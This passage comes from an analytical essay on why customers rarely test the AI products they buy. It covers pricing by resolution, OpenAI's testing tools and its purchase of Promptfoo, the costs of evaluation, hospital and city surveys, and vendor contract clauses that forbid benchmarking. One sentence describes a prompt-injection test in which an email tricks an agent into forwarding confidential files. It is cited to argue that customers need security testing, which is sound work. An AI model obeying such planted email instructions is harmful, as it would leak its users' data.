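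That suspicion would often be unfair. Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, but the chance that an AI agent settles a request also depends on the customer's help pages, its refund policy and what people write in about. A vendor with an excellent agent could sensibly refuse payment by result from a client whose help pages are five years out of date. Payment by result also protects the customer less than a full warranty would, because the customer pays nothing for a failure but gets no compensation for the harm it does.

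The bigger weakness is how resolutions are counted. Suppose 1,000 of the 6,000 counted resolutions were people who gave up. The shop pays Zendesk $1,500 for them, as much as it would pay for 1,000 problems that were really solved, so Zendesk can earn the same money through a loose counting rule as through the engineering work of solving more problems. The shop is in effect paying $1.80 for each of the 5,000 real resolutions. Salesforce charges $2.00 for each case in which the person confirms that the problem is solved. If it solved the same 5,000 problems and 3,500 people confirmed, the bill would be $7,000, or $1.40 per real resolution. Salesforce would then cost the shop less despite its higher list price, which a customer could not have seen by comparing price lists.

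Checking the count takes a customer much less work than a full evaluation. One person could read 200 of the counted conversations in ten hours, at three minutes each. If 33 had been counted wrongly, the customer could be fairly sure that between 11% and 22% of the whole count was wrong, which is enough to dispute an invoice. But the customer needs the conversation logs to do this, and some transcripts will not show whether the problem went away.

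Even an honest count of resolutions can include wrong answers. If an agent wrongly tells someone that no refund is available, that person may never ask again, and the vendor collects its $1.50. Payment by result might even lead some customers to test less, because they take a monthly invoice with thousands of resolutions as evidence that the agent works.

### OpenAI's testing tools

If vendors gain from testing, we might expect them to help customers do it, and OpenAI did. In 2024 it launched Evals, a product that let developers set test questions and grading criteria and see how a model performed. It later added an API for running the tests automatically. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Evals API for systematic prompt testing*, the API also worked with other companies' models if they accepted requests in OpenAI's format. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced more features,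 including grading for every step an agent takes and built-in support for testing rivals' models. OpenAI charged nothing for the tools beyond its normal API prices.

OpenAI even paid for customers to run their tests on models from Google, Anthropic and others, up to a monthly limit of $5 for its smallest eligible customers and $200 for its largest, according to its *Evaluate external models*. At $36 per 1,000 documents, $5 would pay for about 140 documents and $200 for about 5,500. A model that gets 90% of 140 documents right has a true accuracy of roughly 85% to 95%, which is precise enough to rule out a bad model but not to choose between two good ones.

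The comparison had other limits. An administrator first had to accept a disclaimer, and OpenAI warned that calls to outside models came with weaker safety guarantees. Tests of outside models also could not include tool calls, in which a model looks something up or acts in another program, so customers could not compare agents properly. Still, OpenAI probably would not have offered to pay for these tests if it wanted to keep customers from learning about competing models.

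On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. The price was undisclosed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Techzine reported that Promptfoo began in 2024 as a free, open-source program and had raised $23.6 million from investors. Its founders said that more than 350,000 developers had used it, as had teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. OpenAI planned to build it into OpenAI Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, so that customers could look for security holes and unwanted behavior while they built. The commercial logic is much the same as with pilots, because OpenAI sells more agents if companies feel safe using them.

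On 3 June OpenAI announced that it would make customers' existing tests in Evals read-only on 31 October and shut the product down on 30 November. OpenAI (2026) recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. The same day, it also announced that it was closing Agent Builder, a visual tool for designing agents, and its store of reusable prompts, so this looks more like a broader cut in products than a move away from testing.

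The move made some extra work for customers. OpenAI's guide tells them to recreate each test by hand, warns that some scores may not match the old ones, and advises them to recheck any test in which one AI model grades another's answers. In *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's forum, the user cboisen reported looking for an export button mentioned in the guide and finding only a file download. Another user explained that the file contains past test results but not enough information to rerun the tests.

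In return, customers can keep Promptfoo tests as files with their own code, instead of in OpenAI's dashboard as with Evals, and run them against any vendor's model. But they lose OpenAI's contribution to the cost of testing its rivals' models.

### A model seller that owns a tool for testing its rivals

One objection is that Promptfoo's users include companies deciding whether to buy from OpenAI or its competitors. TinyFish's *Who Owns the Trust Layer* pointed out that, before the deal, Promptfoo belonged to none of the companies whose models it tested. TinyFish compared the deal to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen auditing Enron while earning more than half of its Enron fees from other work. TinyFish worries less about rigged scores than about gradual influence over which risks the tool looks for and what counts as safe enough. A commenter on the forum Hacker News feared that if testing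 became part of OpenAI's own models, teams building on Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini would lose their independent tool.

D'Angelo had already promised, in an earlier comment, that the code would stay public under the same license and that Promptfoo would keep supporting multiple providers. The license is the permissive MIT license, and the core testing program runs entirely on the customer's own computers, according to the research site Sacra. This is a good answer to the fear of rigged results, because customers write their own test cases, can read every answer and can inspect the code that scores them. If OpenAI abandoned the program or made it worse, anyone could continue developing it from the last good version.

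TinyFish also conceded that the deal should lead to more security testing by building it into OpenAI Frontier. Most teams skip this testing because it sits outside the software they work in, and an independent tool doesn't protect teams that don't use it.

But the license does not require OpenAI to keep improving the public version. Testing software goes stale quickly as new models and new kinds of attack appear, and OpenAI has more to gain from adding features to its own platform than from helping a customer evaluate Gemini. It could let the free program fall slightly behind without breaking any promise. Customers could see this in the public code, which shows how soon Promptfoo supports each new model from Anthropic or Google and whether the newest tests work on them.

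## The case that customers themselves are the obstacle

Anyone can download the testing tool Promptfoo for free, but the customer still has to write the test cases, work out the right answers and read the results. If customers are the main obstacle, this work would deter most of them even if every vendor cooperated fully. Testing takes skilled labor, much of the benefit goes to other organizations, and the manager who chose a system gains little from learning that it was a poor choice.

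### What a useful test costs

Suppose a customer grades a system's answers on 200 of its own documents and finds that 90% are right. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or about 4 percentage points either way, so the true accuracy probably lies between 86% and 94%. A rival that is right 92% of the time would fall inside that range.

Comparing two systems takes many more documents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between accuracies p and q, with a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there, the customer needs about

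documents per system = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

For 90% and 92%, this comes to about 3,200 documents per system. The table assumes that someone paid $40 an hour marks each answer in three minutes, and that both systems cost $36 per 1,000 documents, the same as Claude Fable 5.2.

| Accuracies to tell apart | Documents per system | Model charges, both systems | Hours of marking | Pay for marking |
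|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 60 | $4 | 6 | $240 |
| 90% and 80% | 200 | $14 | 20 | $800 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 | $49 | 68 | $2,720 |
| 90% and 92% | 3,200 | $230 | 320 | $12,800 |

In every row, the vendors' charges are less than 2% of the total, so cheaper tokens would do very little to encourage this kind of testing. Customers can reasonably blame the cost of marking for not knowing which of two good systems is slightly better, but not for buying a bad one, since a day's work would usually expose a system that is wrong 30% of the time.

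Customers can save some of this labor by testing both systems on the same documents. If exactly one system is right on only 6% of them, about 1,200 documents are enough, instead of 3,200.

Small customers may still be right not to test the systems they buy. If testing led to a gain of two percentage points in accuracy, a clinic that processes 1,000 documents a month would avoid 240 errors a year. At $5 to fix each error, it would save $1,200 a year, far less than the $13,000 cost of the test. A company that processes a million documents a month would save $1.2 million a year from the same gain. Customers that cannot easily leave their vendor benefit less from testing because they are less able to act on the results.

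Expert marking at $150 an hour would raise the cost of the 320 hours to $48,000. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents. Two of those teams had spent months collecting and labeling data because their regulated fields had no public test sets.

Computing also makes up a larger share of the cost of an evaluation when the system is an agent. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps per task, reading an average of 30,000 tokens and writing 500 at each step. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, one run costs $5.20, so running 3,200 tasks once on each of two systems would cost about $33,000. If a person needs ten minutes to check each run, checking would cost about $43,000. The vendors' charges would then be over 40% of the total, even though the customer has run each task only once and an agent that succeeds on one attempt may fail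 on the next. Discounts for text the model has already processed would lower the bill, but token prices could plausibly discourage a customer from testing agents in a way that they wouldn't for documents.

### Tests that help other buyers

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can easily be kept from using it. Published test results come close. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same model, and a thorough test costs $20,000 and is worth $5,000 to each of them. The test would be worth $500,000 to the group, but no hospital would pay for it alone. If it were worth $30,000 to each, a hospital would gain $10,000 by running the test, but $30,000 by waiting for another hospital to run it and publish the results.

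A well-known test of a hospital AI system shows how far such benefits can spread. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells the most widely used electronic health record in US hospitals, released a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes how University of Michigan researchers checked the model against nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2021. When they compared a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would score 50%. Only 12% of the patients who triggered an alert went on to develop sepsis.

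Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition and wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians stepped in, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team ignored scores that came after a clinician had already acted, since a warning is of little use by then. A hospital could have understood Epic's figure correctly and still expected far more help than it got.

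Epic released a second version in 2022, which dealt with some of these problems and let hospitals tune the model on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version did better than the old one at every site, scoring 82% to 92% on the measure for which Michigan had found 63%, while the old one scored 65% to 84%. The new version still produced many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

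Hospitals far from Michigan could learn from the 2021 study for free, but many seem not to have acted on it. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the old one. The organizations using the old version had access to four years of published evidence against it. They may have had good reasons to wait, because switching takes work and there was little independent evidence yet that the new version was better. But the cost of testing can't explain why they didn't act on results that somebody else had already paid for.

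Test results also transfer only partly from one hospital to another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to send alerts at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait until 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes similar variation in the old model across nine hospitals. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the current model's tuning features are meant to deal with this. Wong and colleagues still recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

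This variation weakens the free-rider argument, because a hospital that waits for someone else's test may get a threshold that is wrong for its own wards. But the warning about Epic's poor definition of sepsis was useful to every customer.

### Who inside the customer wants to know

The person who decides whether to test a system may have different interests from the organization. Suppose a department head persuades her hospital to buy a system for $200,000 a year, and there is a 30% chance that it is no better than what it replaced. A conclusive $20,000 test is worth about $60,000 to the hospital in the first year alone. But a good result would only confirm what her colleagues already assume, and a bad one would show that she had wasted the hospital's money.

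The argument that customers themselves are the obstacle is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Interviews in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a study of European hospitals, suggest a more ordinary problem. Purchases often depended on one motivated doctor or other employee, who often lacked the time or technical knowledge to manage the whole process. If that person must also organize the test of the system, they will be overstretched and already convinced of its value.

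### How seven US cities buy AI

The best evidence on how organizations make these decisions comes from local government. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them in IT or innovation departments. They recruited through professional contacts and introductions, which favored large cities, and did not interview vendors.

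In a formal purchase, a city publishes its requirements, staff score the vendors' proposals, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. But cities often acquired AI in other ways. Employees could buy cheap tools with a city purchasing card, sign up for free ones, accept donations, or join a contract that another government had already negotiated. In one city, an IT leader had little chance of knowing about purchases below a certain price. Another city sent everything involving a vendor, including donations, through a central review, so cities can close these gaps if they want to.

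Vendors' pricing can still contribute to the problem. A subscription that one employee buys for a few dollars a month may stay under the spending limit above which the city requires a review, while a citywide contract would exceed it. The subscription then gets less scrutiny than a large annual contract would, even if the vendor didn't intend this.

Formal review did not guarantee a test either. When vendors kept a system behind a paywall, cities had to sign a contract before they could use it. Some staff did not know what to ask. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor. Others got answers they could not judge. A privacy specialist whom the researchers call Jennifer described asking vendors for a statistical measure of performance and then wondering, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?"

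Many employees felt that they had little leverage. Vendors refused to provide accuracy figures for different demographic groups, would not change contract terms, and often cited intellectual property when they withheld information. One IT director in the study refused a purchase because the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". Her city required an AI review before any such purchase and treated that answer as unacceptable. In other cities, reviewers could not stop purchases, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

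Rebecca's refusal shows that a customer can penalize a vendor for secrecy, but she needed a rule and the authority to enforce it. Without them, staff have less reason to test, because a bad result may change nothing.

Cities also disagreed about who should test a system after its purchase. One city's gunshot-detection vendor supplied neither performance results nor advice on how to measure them, so the staff developed their own measures. Four of the 19 interviewees described evaluating systems themselves. Seven, including Rebecca, thought the vendor should be responsible for monitoring performance. Some of their colleagues noted that vendors have little reason to report unfavorable results.

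### What hospitals report

The best survey data on customers comes from hospitals and is mostly about predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of infection or of missing an appointment. A 2025 *Health Affairs* study covered more than 2,400 US hospitals that answered a 2023 survey. About 65% used AI or predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

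These figures probably understate how many hospitals did some testing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the same survey and its 2024 successor. In 2023, 63% of hospitals that used predictive models had tested all or most of them for accuracy, and another 17% had tested some or a few. In 2024 the figures were 71% and 11%, and 15% didn't know, which leaves about 3% that said they had tested none. The share that had tested all or most models for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The hospitals reported this themselves, and "tested" could mean a careful study or a quick look at a few dozen patients.

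The gap in testing between hospitals in larger systems and independent hospitals is widening, though the averages don't show it. In one year, the share that tested all or most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in larger systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because a system can spread the cost of one test over many hospitals. Paige Nong, who led the *Health Affairs* study, told Tradeoffs in *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025) that poorly resourced hospitals must either use tools they can't check or miss out on whatever benefits AI offers.

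Some hospitals also adopted newer AI tools without consistently testing their older ones. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that about a third of the hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 did not consistently test them for accuracy or bias or monitor them after installation. More than a quarter of this group already used generative AI, which produces text such as medical notes. By 2025, 77% of all hospitals used it, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Generative AI is probably harder to test than predictive models, because a hospital can look up whether a patient developed sepsis, but somebody has to read a note to find out whether it is right.

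### What teams that run agents report

Teams that build AI agents have more technical skill than most customers, and they usually have direct access to the models they buy. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 such teams in 2025, 17 of which used proprietary models. Fifteen teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on users' feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the system. Of the other five, one built a benchmark from scratch with experts' answers, and four assembled theirs from material such as support tickets and logs.

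Pan and colleagues also surveyed people whose agents were in use or in a pilot. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% had people check the output, 52% had an AI model grade it and 42% used fixed rules. Many used more than one method. These teams evaluate their agents, but few have a test they could readily rerun on a rival vendor's model to compare scores.

Their reasons had little to do with vendors. A team that adapts its agent to each client can't use one benchmark for all of them. Teams that write code with AI can find errors quickly by running the code, but a team whose agent handles insurance approvals may learn about a mistake only when a payment fails to arrive or a patient's treatment is delayed. A more open model vendor would not solve either problem.

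*AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 companies that sell AI products. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their products, 19 relied on developers to test them as a side task, and 17 had little confidence that updating to a new model improved them. Many such companies are both customers of model vendors and vendors themselves, and they have an obvious commercial reason to know whether their products work. These findings weaken the theory that vendors hide what they know, because some vendors evidently don't know much about how well their products work.

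### Whether customers or vendors start the problem

None of these surveys compares customers who pay in different ways, so they can't show how much of the problem comes from vendors' revenue models. The agent teams are the clearest case of customers testing little for their own reasons, since they could run as many test cases as they liked. The cities provide the clearest evidence of vendors hindering evaluation.

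The hospital data fit both explanations. In 2024, 80% of hospitals that used the market-leading vendor of health records tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other vendors' customers. The leading vendor might make testing easier, or it might have richer customers. Hospitals that built their own models also tested more, which the *Health Affairs* researchers attributed mainly to skill, since building and testing a model take similar expertise. But a hospital also doesn't need a vendor's permission to inspect a model it built. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* concludes that most hospitals lack the staff and infrastructure to oversee AI, but the studies it reviews don't establish that this shortage caused the other problems.

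Vendors and customers can also shape each other's behavior, so the same vendor, charging the same prices, could settle into either producing performance results or not. Suppose a vendor hopes to sell to 100 cities, earns $10,000 from each, and would have to spend $100,000 to produce proper results. If only five cities would refuse to buy without them, the vendor loses $50,000 by not producing them but saves $100,000. If 20 would refuse, it would lose $200,000, so it pays for the results. The other 80 cities then get them too, and their staff learn what to ask the next vendor.

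In this example, the vendor changes its mind when more than ten cities refuse to buy. Rebecca's would be only one of those refusals, and most of the benefit would go to cities that had never asked for the data. Refusing to buy therefore has the same weakness as testing, because the city that does it takes on the burden while the others can wait.

A change in pricing would separate the causes better, because the customers and the product stay largely the same. GitHub's switch from a flat fee to credits for Copilot in June 2026 could serve as one such test. If the flat fee had discouraged testing, business customers should have started comparing models more carefully after the switch, especially those whose bills rose. If they tested as little as before, the more likely explanation would be their own lack of time, skill or interest.

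## Contract terms that restrict testing

Benchmark restrictions are contract terms that forbid or set conditions on testing a product or publishing the results. Some vendors forbid customers to benchmark at all, while others allow testing but not publication. These terms are the most direct evidence that vendors can discourage evaluation, because a customer's lack of time or skill can't explain terms that the vendor wrote. But vendors with similar pricing models have very different terms, which weakens the evidence that business models explain the restrictions.

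### The DeWitt clause

In 1983 David DeWitt and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a benchmark that ran the same queries on several database systems. They named the products, and Oracle's did badly. By DeWitt's account, Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison called the head of DeWitt's department and demanded that DeWitt be fired. DeWitt kept his job, but Oracle changed its license so that customers needed its consent to disclose benchmark results. Other database companies copied the term, which became known as the DeWitt clause.

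Oracle's customers could still run tests for themselves, but others lost the chance to read the results. In 2009 DeWitt co-wrote a paper that compared two named systems with a commercial database it called only "DBMS-X". Readers could learn that a major vendor's product was fast, but not which product to buy.

Some vendors later turned against the DeWitt clause. In November 2021 Databricks, which sells data-processing software, dropped its own restriction during a public argument with its rival Snowflake over whose system was faster. It also added a term under which any competitor that benchmarked Databricks would lose the protection of its own DeWitt clause. AWS has a similar term. A blogger whose post was reposted on Hacklines wondered whether it lets Amazon respond to rivals protected by a DeWitt clause, and compared the effect to copyleft, the rule that people who build on certain free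 software must share their work on the same terms.

### What AI vendors allow

The table below covers terms for the cloud services of AWS (2026) and the language models of Anthropic. It also covers the *Additional Terms* (2025) of Mistral AI, a French model developer, and the *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025) of Cohere, a Canadian one. The *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026) of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, apply to business customers. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) applied to business customers of its Grok models, but xAI has since replaced that version.

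| Vendor | Version | Benchmarking by the customer | Benchmarking by an outsider for the customer | Publishing the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 11 May 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if others can repeat the test and AWS may test the customer's products |
| Cognition | 15 January 2026 | No clause | Open to consultants the customer has authorized | Forbidden |
| Cohere | 8 April 2025 | Forbidden | Forbidden | No separate clause |
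| xAI | 12 May 2026 (since replaced) | Forbidden | Forbidden | No separate clause |
| Anthropic | Copy of November 2026 | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Mistral AI | 28 November 2025 | No clause | No clause | No clause |

Terms vary among three other large vendors. Google Cloud's benchmarking clause resembles AWS's. Customers may test its services, and they may publish the results if others can repeat the test and Google may test the customer's products. They need Google's written consent to run or publish tests on behalf of another very large cloud provider. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 forbade customers to reverse engineer its models or train competing ones on the outputs, but had no clause on benchmarks. OpenAI later paid for customers to test rivals' models, which suggests it did not want to stop comparisons. Microsoft's license for its SQL Server database requires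 customers to get written approval before disclosing benchmark results, but a competitor that uses its Azure cloud has had to waive its own restrictions on benchmarking.

Cohere and Anthropic both sell access to language models by the token, but only Cohere forbids benchmarking; Anthropic's terms don't mention it. Per-token pricing therefore can't explain the restriction. AWS, the largest cloud company, allows benchmarks on conditions, while Cohere, Cognition and xAI, all much younger, restrict them. This runs against the argument that newcomers need comparisons to win business from established vendors. Habit may be part of the explanation, since restrictions on benchmarking have been common in software contracts for decades and a young company's lawyers often start from an existing contract.

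### Customers who must evaluate but may not benchmark

Under xAI's May 2026 terms, customers could not use any tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" its services, or allow anyone else to do so. The same terms required customers to evaluate the accuracy of outputs as appropriate for their use, including through human review. xAI accepted no liability for damage caused by wrong outputs. Customers therefore carried the risk of wrong answers but could not use benchmarking, one of the usual ways to measure that risk.

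A lawyer could reconcile the two terms by distinguishing outputs from services. On that reading, an employee who checks each answer before using it is evaluating outputs, and a company that runs 200 test questions through a script to get a score is benchmarking the service. But xAI did not define benchmarking, and the ban covered the use of "any tools", so the customer's safest method would be to check answers by hand, which is slow. At the marking rates used earlier, checking 200 answers this way costs $400. An automated check, repeated after every model update, would be cheaper in the long run but more likely to break the contract.

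xAI could monitor accounts for breaches and close them immediately. By default, customers paid for a year in advance and got no refund on termination. A customer that had paid $120,000 and lost its account after three months would forfeit $90,000, in addition to whatever it cost to move its work elsewhere.

A lawsuit would have been a weaker threat because the contract ruled out claims for lost revenue and goodwill, which would make up most of xAI's losses from an unfavorable benchmark. The contract normally capped each side's liability at the fees for the previous 12 months, but the cap did not apply to a list of forbidden uses that included benchmarking. On paper, a customer could owe more for running a benchmark than xAI would owe for breaking most of its own promises.

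Cohere's restriction is broader. Customers may not access the service for "monitoring its availability, performance or functionality", or for any other benchmarking or competitive purpose. Taken literally, this bans automatic checks that the service is working, which companies routinely run on outside suppliers they depend on. Cohere probably doesn't intend that, but the customer has to rely on its goodwill. A separate clause forbids any use that harms Cohere's reputation, which could apply to a customer that published poor results. The terms are more explicit about testing early-access products, which Cohere invites customers to evaluate, than about testing finished ones.

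Cohere's terms allow it to use what customers submit to improve and benchmark its products. xAI's terms allowed it to use customer data for research and benchmarking after removing identifying details, unless the customer chose a service that retains no data.

### When only the vendor can publish

Cognition lets customers test its products, but they may not "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information" about them. They must also judge for themselves whether an output suits their purpose. A bank could give Devin 100 programming tasks, find that it completes 50 and decide not to renew, but it could not publish the result on its engineering blog.

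Cognition may use customers' names and logos in its marketing. A customer that agrees in writing also takes part in a case study describing the project's outcome. Suppose ten customers each try an agent on 100 tasks, and it completes 30, 35, 40 and so on up to 75, for an average of 52.5. If the vendor turns the best three results into case studies, the published results average 70. Prospective customers would then overestimate the agent's typical performance, even if each case study were accurate.

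This is the selective disclosure that Milgrom analyzed, except that here the customers hold the bad news. In his model, buyers can grow suspicious when a seller stays silent, but the contract keeps customers silent whether the product is good or bad. A prospective buyer who noticed the clause might treat it as a warning, as Grossman's buyers treat a missing label. But good vendors use such clauses too, and few buyers ask what a competitor's customers are allowed to say.

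A publication ban also does more damage when testing is expensive. In the earlier example, a $20,000 test was worth $5,000 to each of 100 hospitals. One hospital or a university might still pay for the test to publish the results. If nobody may publish, the test is worth only $5,000 to whoever runs it, so nobody runs it.

### Restrictions that do not mention benchmarks

A vendor can restrict useful tests without a clause against benchmarking. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in Mistral AI's main commercial terms that forbids "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its products and attempts to bypass their moderation. Such a ban separates attacks from quality checks fairly well for ordinary software, but the two overlap for AI agents. For example, a company whose agent reads incoming email needs to know whether a stranger could write a message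 that tricks the agent into forwarding confidential files. The obvious test is to send the agent such messages, which looks a lot like vulnerability testing.

Mistral AI also forbids customers to copy or store the outside content that its web-search feature displays, which makes it harder to record which sources a search answer relied on and check them later. Mistral AI may audit customers that run its models on their own computers to check that they keep to the contract. It may do this once a year, with ten business days' notice and access to their premises. Its Additional Terms give these customers no matching right to inspect its systems.

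AWS treats unfinished products differently from finished ones. It owns whatever customers report to it about a test version, and customers may use their findings only to evaluate that version internally. They may not even reveal that a private test version exists. There is a reasonable case for this, because a published score for an early version may mislead people about the final one. But customers can't share their findings with each other until the product goes on general sale, and by then some have already built on it.

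Terms can also change during a contract. Anthropic, for example, can update its commercial terms 30 days after posting the new version, so a contract without a benchmark clause could later gain one. Mistral AI used to let customers object to a harmful change and keep the old terms for up to 12 months. According to ConductAtlas, Mistral's revised terms from 5 August 2026 removed that option for its main commercial contract, and a customer that dislikes a change must now stop using the service.

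The largest survey of AI terms, *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026), does not show how common benchmark restrictions are because they were not among the clauses studied. Newman and Sawicki collected the terms of 86 tools between January and May 2025 and looked for copyright clauses and 16 types of dispute clause. They chose the tools from a venture-capital firm's list of the 50 most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track. They left out the main cloud AI services and four business products whose vendors rely heavily on private contracts. The public terms of business products may therefore differ from what large customers sign. A bank with a big enough budget can ask a vendor to delete the benchmark clause, but a small firm that buys online usually has to accept it.

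A substantial majority of the terms studied exclude warranties and any promises the provider made outside the contract. If a salesperson says a tool is 95% accurate and it turns out to be 80% accurate, the customer may have no legal claim, so customers need to run their own tests before signing. Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework*, a summary by the think tank that published the paper, reports that 96% of the terms let providers make changes without the user's consent and 42% do not require them to give users meaningful notice.

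Consumer products also make the user responsible for outputs. AIAL, a research group on AI accountability in Dublin, examined the terms of six consumer services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All six made the user solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the provider's requirements, though the user could reach the underlying model only through the service. None explained how users could control the outputs.

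### Why vendors want these terms

Vendors have a fair complaint that tests can be misleading. A system that is right 90% of the time will score 80% or lower on about 13% of tests that use only 20 documents, and if customers published their results, those low scores might well attract the most attention. Scores also depend on the tester's instructions and on the model's settings and version, so a careless tester can get a poor result from a good system, and a rival can do so on purpose.

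AWS's clause addresses much of this without a ban. Customers who publish a benchmark must include everything that others need to repeat it. Readers can then see if the test used only 20 documents or an unusual setting, and AWS can rerun it and publish a reply. A competitor that benchmarks AWS must also let AWS benchmark the competitor's products and publish the results, even if the competitor's own terms forbid this.

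Some vendors may also worry that a competitor will use a test to collect outputs and train a copy of the model. A ban on building competing products addresses this more precisely than a restriction on testing. Anthropic's terms include such a ban but do not restrict benchmarks, so a hospital can compare Claude with a rival model, while the rival's developer cannot use Claude to train its own.

Security justifies restricting some tests more than others. A vendor has good reason to stop customers from trying to break into servers that hold other customers' data. But a benchmark consists of ordinary requests that the customer pays for. Testing 3,200 documents at 2,500 tokens each uses 8 million tokens, a small fraction of what a customer processing a million such documents a month would use. xAI treated this routine purchase check like an attack by putting benchmarking in the same clause as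 scanning and penetration.

AWS's conditions also hinder the most useful tests. A hospital that tests an AI scribe on real consultations cannot publish the recordings, so it cannot meet the requirement to give readers everything they need to repeat the test. It could publish a test on invented conversations, but that would show less about how the scribe performs with real patients. The clause also requires customers to give AWS the same information, and the wording appears to cover even a customer that runs a benchmark and publishes nothing. A vendor that has the test questions could tune its system to them, which would make the customer's next test less useful.

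A better rule for private data might let customers publish the method, the number of cases and the scores, and have an independent body rerun the test on the confidential documents if the vendor disputes the result. This would add costs only when the vendor objected.

### Whether the clauses hold up

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that AI developers could enforce many of their terms in US courts. They found that developers had suspended some accounts, but that no developer had sought damages or a court order against people who broke the terms. Many developers also have a reason to hesitate, because they trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbid this, and a court victory for strict online terms could hurt them in other cases.

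One legal argument against these terms is that AI companies probably don't own the copyright in their models' outputs, and some US courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright does not protect. This argument works well against a ban on reusing outputs, but it is weaker against benchmark clauses, because a ban on testing a service or reporting its error rate is not mainly about copying. Business customers have also usually signed a contract or clicked to accept the terms, which US courts generally treat as binding.

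Henderson and Lemley's points about competition and public policy are more promising for testers. They note that courts are more wary of a company that sells access only to buyers who agree not to compete than of one that refuses to sell. A customer could argue that a ban on comparing products also protects the vendor from competition, though it is uncertain how a court would respond. The contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so a newspaper would not breach it by receiving a customer's test results, though the customer might by supplying them.

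Breaking a vendor's terms also carries less legal risk than it once did. Some US courts used to treat a breach of a website's terms as a possible violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. Henderson and Lemley read the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* as largely ending this for people with lawful access to a service.

The best-known court ruling on a benchmark restriction predates today's AI. In 1999 the magazine *Network World* reviewed several firewalls, including one from the security software company Network Associates. The company objected, citing a term that forbade customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court ordered Network Associates to stop using the language. The court ruled on the fairly narrow ground that the company had presented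 the ban under the words "rules and regulations", which could lead buyers to believe that the law forbade them to publish. A vendor that plainly presents the ban as its own contract term could argue that the ruling does not apply.

The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 offers broader protection, but not to most business customers. It voids terms in standard contracts that stop people from publishing reviews and performance assessments of what they bought, and it covers an individual who is a party to the contract. A self-employed programmer who accepted Cognition's standard terms might therefore be free to publish a test of Devin, but a bank with the same contract probably would not be. Because the Act protects reviews rather than the testing behind them, it would do little about a term like Cohere's that forbids benchmarking.

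In practice, people regularly publish benchmarks of these products. LMArena, a site where visitors compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, has ranked models from both xAI and Cohere. Vendors often welcome such rankings and quote them when they do well. In January 2025 Answer.AI, a small research company, described a month of using Cognition's Devin. Devin failed 14 of 20 tasks, succeeded at three and gave unclear results on the other three. Cognition's January 2026 terms forbid this kind of report.

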